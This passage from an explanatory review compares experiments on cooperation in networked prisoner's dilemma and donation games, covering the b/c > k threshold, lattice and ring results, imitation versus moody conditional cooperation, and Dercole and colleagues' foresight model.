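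In the first experiment, 109 Yale students played 50 rounds in groups of about eight, with k = 2 and b/c = 6. Players in seven of the 13 groups kept their places on the ring. In the other six groups, the researchers reshuffled the players before each round. Cooperation stayed high on the fixed rings but declined in the reshuffled groups, and the difference was significant in the second half of the game.

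The second experiment recruited 1,163 people online and covered all nine combinations of k and b/c, with four groups of about 24 for each. The game lasted 15 rounds, but participants did not know this. In the three treatments where b/c exceeded k, cooperation levelled off in the second half of the game, while in the other six, taken together, it kept falling. Cooperation also declined when Rand and colleagues repeated the three successful treatments with reshuffled neighbours, so a high ratio was not enough by itself.

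Cooperators clustered where b/c exceeded k, as the theory predicts. In those treatments, cooperators had more cooperating neighbours than defectors did, and defectors did not earn significantly more than cooperators. In the other treatments, no clusters formed and defectors earned more than cooperators.

Cooperation in the last round was no higher when b/c equalled k than when b/c was below k, which supports a threshold at k. But with only nine combinations of b/c and k, a gradual effect of higher benefits and fewer neighbours could produce a similar pattern.

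### Three lattice experiments

Earlier experiments on lattices had found little or no benefit from fixed neighbours. In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010) divided 400 students into groups of 16, each on a 4 × 4 lattice with four neighbours per player. Mutual cooperation paid each player €0.30 per neighbour and mutual defection paid €0.10, while a defector facing a cooperator got €0.40 and the cooperator got nothing. These payoffs are equivalent to a donation game with b/c = 3, plus a fixed payment of €0.10 per neighbour.

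Fifteen groups kept the same neighbours for 25 rounds, and ten had new neighbours every round. Cooperation began at 70.0% with fixed neighbours and 70.6% with changing ones, then fell in both. The two treatments did not differ significantly.

Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, placed 169 students on a 13 × 13 lattice where each had eight neighbours. Mutual cooperation paid 7 cents, a defector facing a cooperator got 10, and anyone facing a defector got nothing. With fixed neighbours, cooperation fell from above 50% to about 20% within roughly 25 rounds. It stayed near 20% while the researchers reshuffled the players every round. When the same people returned to fixed positions, cooperation started at 32% and fell again.

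In *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012) used the same payoff values with 1,229 high-school students. They put 625 on a 25 × 25 lattice with four neighbours each, and the other 604 on a network where each student had between 2 and 16 neighbours. Cooperation fell from about 60% to about 30% on both networks.

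### How much the ratio of benefit to cost explains

Rand and colleagues argue that most earlier experiments found no benefit from networks because b/c was too low for the number of neighbours. Some of those experiments did not use a donation game. For them, Rand and colleagues replace b/c with the ratio

(T + R − S − P)/(T + P − R − S)

where R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting on a cooperator and S for cooperating with a defector. In the donation game this ratio equals b/c. With payoffs of 7, 10, 0 and 0 it is 17/3, or 5.67.

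The next table compares this ratio with k and with τ, the exact threshold for unconditional helpers, which is noticeably higher than k in small groups:

| Experiment | Players per network | k | b/c or equivalent | τ | Cooperation with fixed neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rand and colleagues, laboratory | about 8 | 2 | 6 | 3 | stable |
| Rand and colleagues, online | about 24 | 2 | 4 or 6 | 2.2 | stable |
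| Rand and colleagues, online | about 24 | 4 | 6 | 5.5 | stable |
| Traulsen and colleagues | 16 | 4 | 3 | 7 | fell from 70% |
| Grujić and colleagues | 169 | 8 | 5.67 | 8.7 | fell to about 20% |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues | 625 | 4 | 5.67 | 4.04 | fell to about 30% |

The ratio was too low in the first two lattice experiments, so the decline there agrees with the theory. It was also too low in several others that Rand and colleagues list. One is *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, which found that cooperation did not spread between neighbours. Each participant had five neighbours, and the effective ratio was 2.67.

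The 25 × 25 lattice is the main exception, because cooperation fell there even though the ratio was high enough. Rand and colleagues note that the experiment had only one group on each network, and suggest that high-school students may experiment more than older participants. Experimentation breaks up clusters, because players surrounded by cooperators sometimes defect anyway. In the successful ring treatments, such players defected 5.1% of the time. Rand and colleagues calculate that, at that rate of random switching, cooperation with four neighbours needs a ratio of 4.99 instead of 4. The students' ratio of 5.67 therefore left little room for more experimentation.

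Kirchkamp and Nagel's earlier experiment also seems to be an exception, since b/c was 5 and players had four neighbours. Its participants did not know the payoff rules and had to work them out from the results, which probably made them experiment more. Dercole, Della Rossa and Piccardi (2018) report in *Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties* that the rings in such experiments had only 18 players. With 18 players, τ is 6.4, so a ratio of 5 may have been too low.

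Traulsen and colleagues had attributed the failure of cooperation on their lattices to random switching. Cooperators there defected 28% of the time when all four neighbours had cooperated, although this figure comes from only 45 decisions. But how often people switch may depend on the game. On the rings, the corresponding rate was 14.1% where b/c did not exceed k, almost three times the rate in the successful treatments. Participants may have abandoned cooperation more readily when they saw that it was unlikely to benefit them.

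### One act for all neighbours

In all the experiments in the table, participants had to take the same action towards all their neighbours in each round, whereas a tit-for-tat player responds to each neighbour separately.

Suppose a player has four neighbours, three who cooperate and one who always defects, with b = 5 and c = 1. If she can choose separately for each neighbour, she helps the three cooperators and refuses the defector, earning 15 − 3 = 12 per round. If she has to treat everyone alike, she can either help them all, earning 11 and giving the defector 5 every round, or refuse them all, which also punishes the three cooperators and may lead them to refuse too. This resembles the crosstalk in Reiter and colleagues' model, where one neighbour's refusal can make a player refuse another.

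In long games, the thresholds for tit-for-tat are close to 1, but they assume that players can punish a defector without hurting anyone else. The low cooperation on lattices is therefore not evidence against them. Dercole and colleagues cite an experiment in which cooperation on fixed networks increased when players could decide separately for each neighbor.

The problem does not arise on a one-way ring because each person can help only one other. Greiner and Levati (2003), in *Indirect Reciprocity in Cyclical Networks*, had participants play repeatedly in rings of three or six. Each person could help the next, and the experimenters tripled whatever was passed on. Some participants stayed with the same group and others changed groups. Cooperation emerged even though nobody could directly repay the person who had helped them. Strategic considerations and group size also mattered.

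Boyd and Richerson's model predicts that group size affects cooperation. At b/c = 3, cooperation on a one-way ring is stable if the continuation probability exceeds 0.58 for three players and 0.80 for six.

### Responding to help rather than to success

The b/c > k rule rests on the assumption that people copy neighbours who earn more, and many participants appear to do so. Traulsen and colleagues found that 62% of early decisions matched the choice of the highest earner in the neighbourhood, and this share rose over time.

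But defectors were nearly always the top earners, so anyone who defected for any reason seemed to be imitating them. To correct for this, Grujić and colleagues randomly moved each player's sequence of choices to another place on the lattice. The shuffled choices matched those of the most successful neighbours about as often as the original choices had, so the apparent imitation was no more than chance would produce. In simulations of the same lattice, players who always imitated the top earner ended up with either no cooperation or almost full cooperation, never the 20% seen in the experiment.

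Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, applied the same test to the data from the 4 × 4 lattices. They found slightly more imitation than chance would produce. Players were also more likely to switch when a neighbour using the other strategy had earned much more. The players may not have been copying success, though, because a cooperator who earns much less than her neighbours has usually also received little help.

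Many participants are better described as moody conditional cooperators. After cooperating, they are more likely to cooperate again if many of their neighbours cooperated. After defecting, they are unlikely to cooperate, and slightly less likely the more their neighbours cooperate. In the last part of the 13 × 13 experiment, 91 of the 169 players fitted this description, while 69 always or mostly defected and nine always or mostly cooperated. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found the same pattern on both of their networks, and differences in payoff did not predict what their participants did next.

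Moody players are less forgiving than tit-for-tat players, and their behaviour may not be direct reciprocity. Grujić and colleagues interpreted it as direct reciprocity because the pattern disappeared when neighbours changed every round. On the 4 × 4 lattices, however, the pattern was equally strong with fixed and changing neighbours. Players there responded to past help even when different people would benefit, which looks more like upstream reciprocity.

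*Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin* offers a simpler explanation, in which people repeat whatever has recently given them a satisfactory payoff. When their neighbours cooperate, cooperators earn enough to cooperate again, and defectors earn even more and defect again. Population structure made no difference to the model's results.

*Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) had reached the same conclusion for a mixture of cooperators, defectors and moody conditional cooperators. In the evolutionary models, clusters help cooperation because cooperators inside them earn more and others copy them. If nobody copies high earners, clusters no longer have this effect.

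Rand and colleagues did not show that their participants imitated successful neighbours, and they suggest another possible reason why cooperation stayed stable on the rings when b exceeded kc. Above this threshold, help from a single neighbour covers the cost of helping all k neighbours, so people may keep cooperating as long as they do not lose by it. This explanation does not fit the two larger lattice experiments, where cooperation fell even though cooperators could never earn less than zero.

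Showing people their neighbours' payoffs may also encourage imitation. The three lattice experiments showed participants these payoffs, but several earlier experiments did not. *Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in heterogeneous populations* suggests deliberately varying this information, or recording which information participants ask for, to find out when people imitate and when they judge only by their own results.

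### Self-interested choice without imitation

Dercole and colleagues point out that copying a successful neighbour can be a mistake. Suppose four cooperators form a square in a lattice of defectors, where everyone has four neighbours, b = 5 and c = 1. Each cooperator earns 6, and a defector next to the square earns 5. If the defector copies the cooperator beside him, he earns only 1, because he has one cooperating neighbour and the cooperator has two.

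In their model, players instead choose the strategy they expect to earn them more. Defectors always defect. Cooperators help, but they may stop playing with a neighbour after he exploits them. They become more willing to try again as time passes, since he may have changed his strategy. In each round, every player reconsiders her strategy with a small probability v. A player who does so compares her expected earnings from cooperating and defecting over a number of future rounds, assuming her neighbours keep their current strategies.

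The condition for cooperation is simplest if players look infinitely far ahead. Let P be the long-run chance that a cooperator plays with a given defecting neighbour in any round. A player with k neighbours, j of them cooperators, expects to earn per round:

- j(b − c) − (k − j)Pc if she cooperates,
- jPb if she defects.

Cooperating is better when

b/c > 1 + (k/j) × P/(1 − P)

where P = [√(4v − 3v²) − v]/[2(1 − v)], or about √v when v is small. For a player with one cooperating neighbour, the thresholds are:

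| Neighbours, k | v = 0.01 | v = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.79 |
| 4 | 1.42 | 2.57 |
| 8 | 1.85 | 4.15 |

As in the b/c > k rule, more neighbours make cooperation harder when cooperators are rare, here because a player must test more defectors for each cooperator who helps her. If players seldom change strategy, cooperators can avoid defectors for longer, which lowers the threshold.

Cooperation requires both reciprocity and foresight. If cooperators never stop playing with defectors, P is 1 and no benefit is large enough to sustain cooperation. A player who considers only the next round always defects, because she loses her neighbours' help later.

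A population of defectors is stable, since j is then zero for everyone. But if b/c is high enough, any two neighbouring cooperators can start a cluster that takes over the network. A lone cooperator will defect when she next reconsiders, but one of her k neighbours is likely to reconsider first and join her. If v is small, the probability of this is about 1 − 1/(k + 1), or 80% with four neighbours.

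Dercole and colleagues simulated networks of 1,000 players, starting with 1% cooperators and letting players look two to five rounds ahead. Cooperation took over when b/c was large enough. The required ratio rose with the number of neighbours and fell as players looked further ahead. When players instead imitated neighbours under strong selection on regular lattices, cooperation died out from the same 1% start, even at a ratio of 5,000.

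The model shows that the threshold can rise with k without imitation, but Dercole and colleagues did not design it to reproduce the existing experiments. Its cooperators can avoid one neighbour while helping another, which the participants on rings and lattices could not do. Dercole and colleagues propose new experiments that allow this, so that researchers can distinguish caution towards one defector from a general decision to defect.
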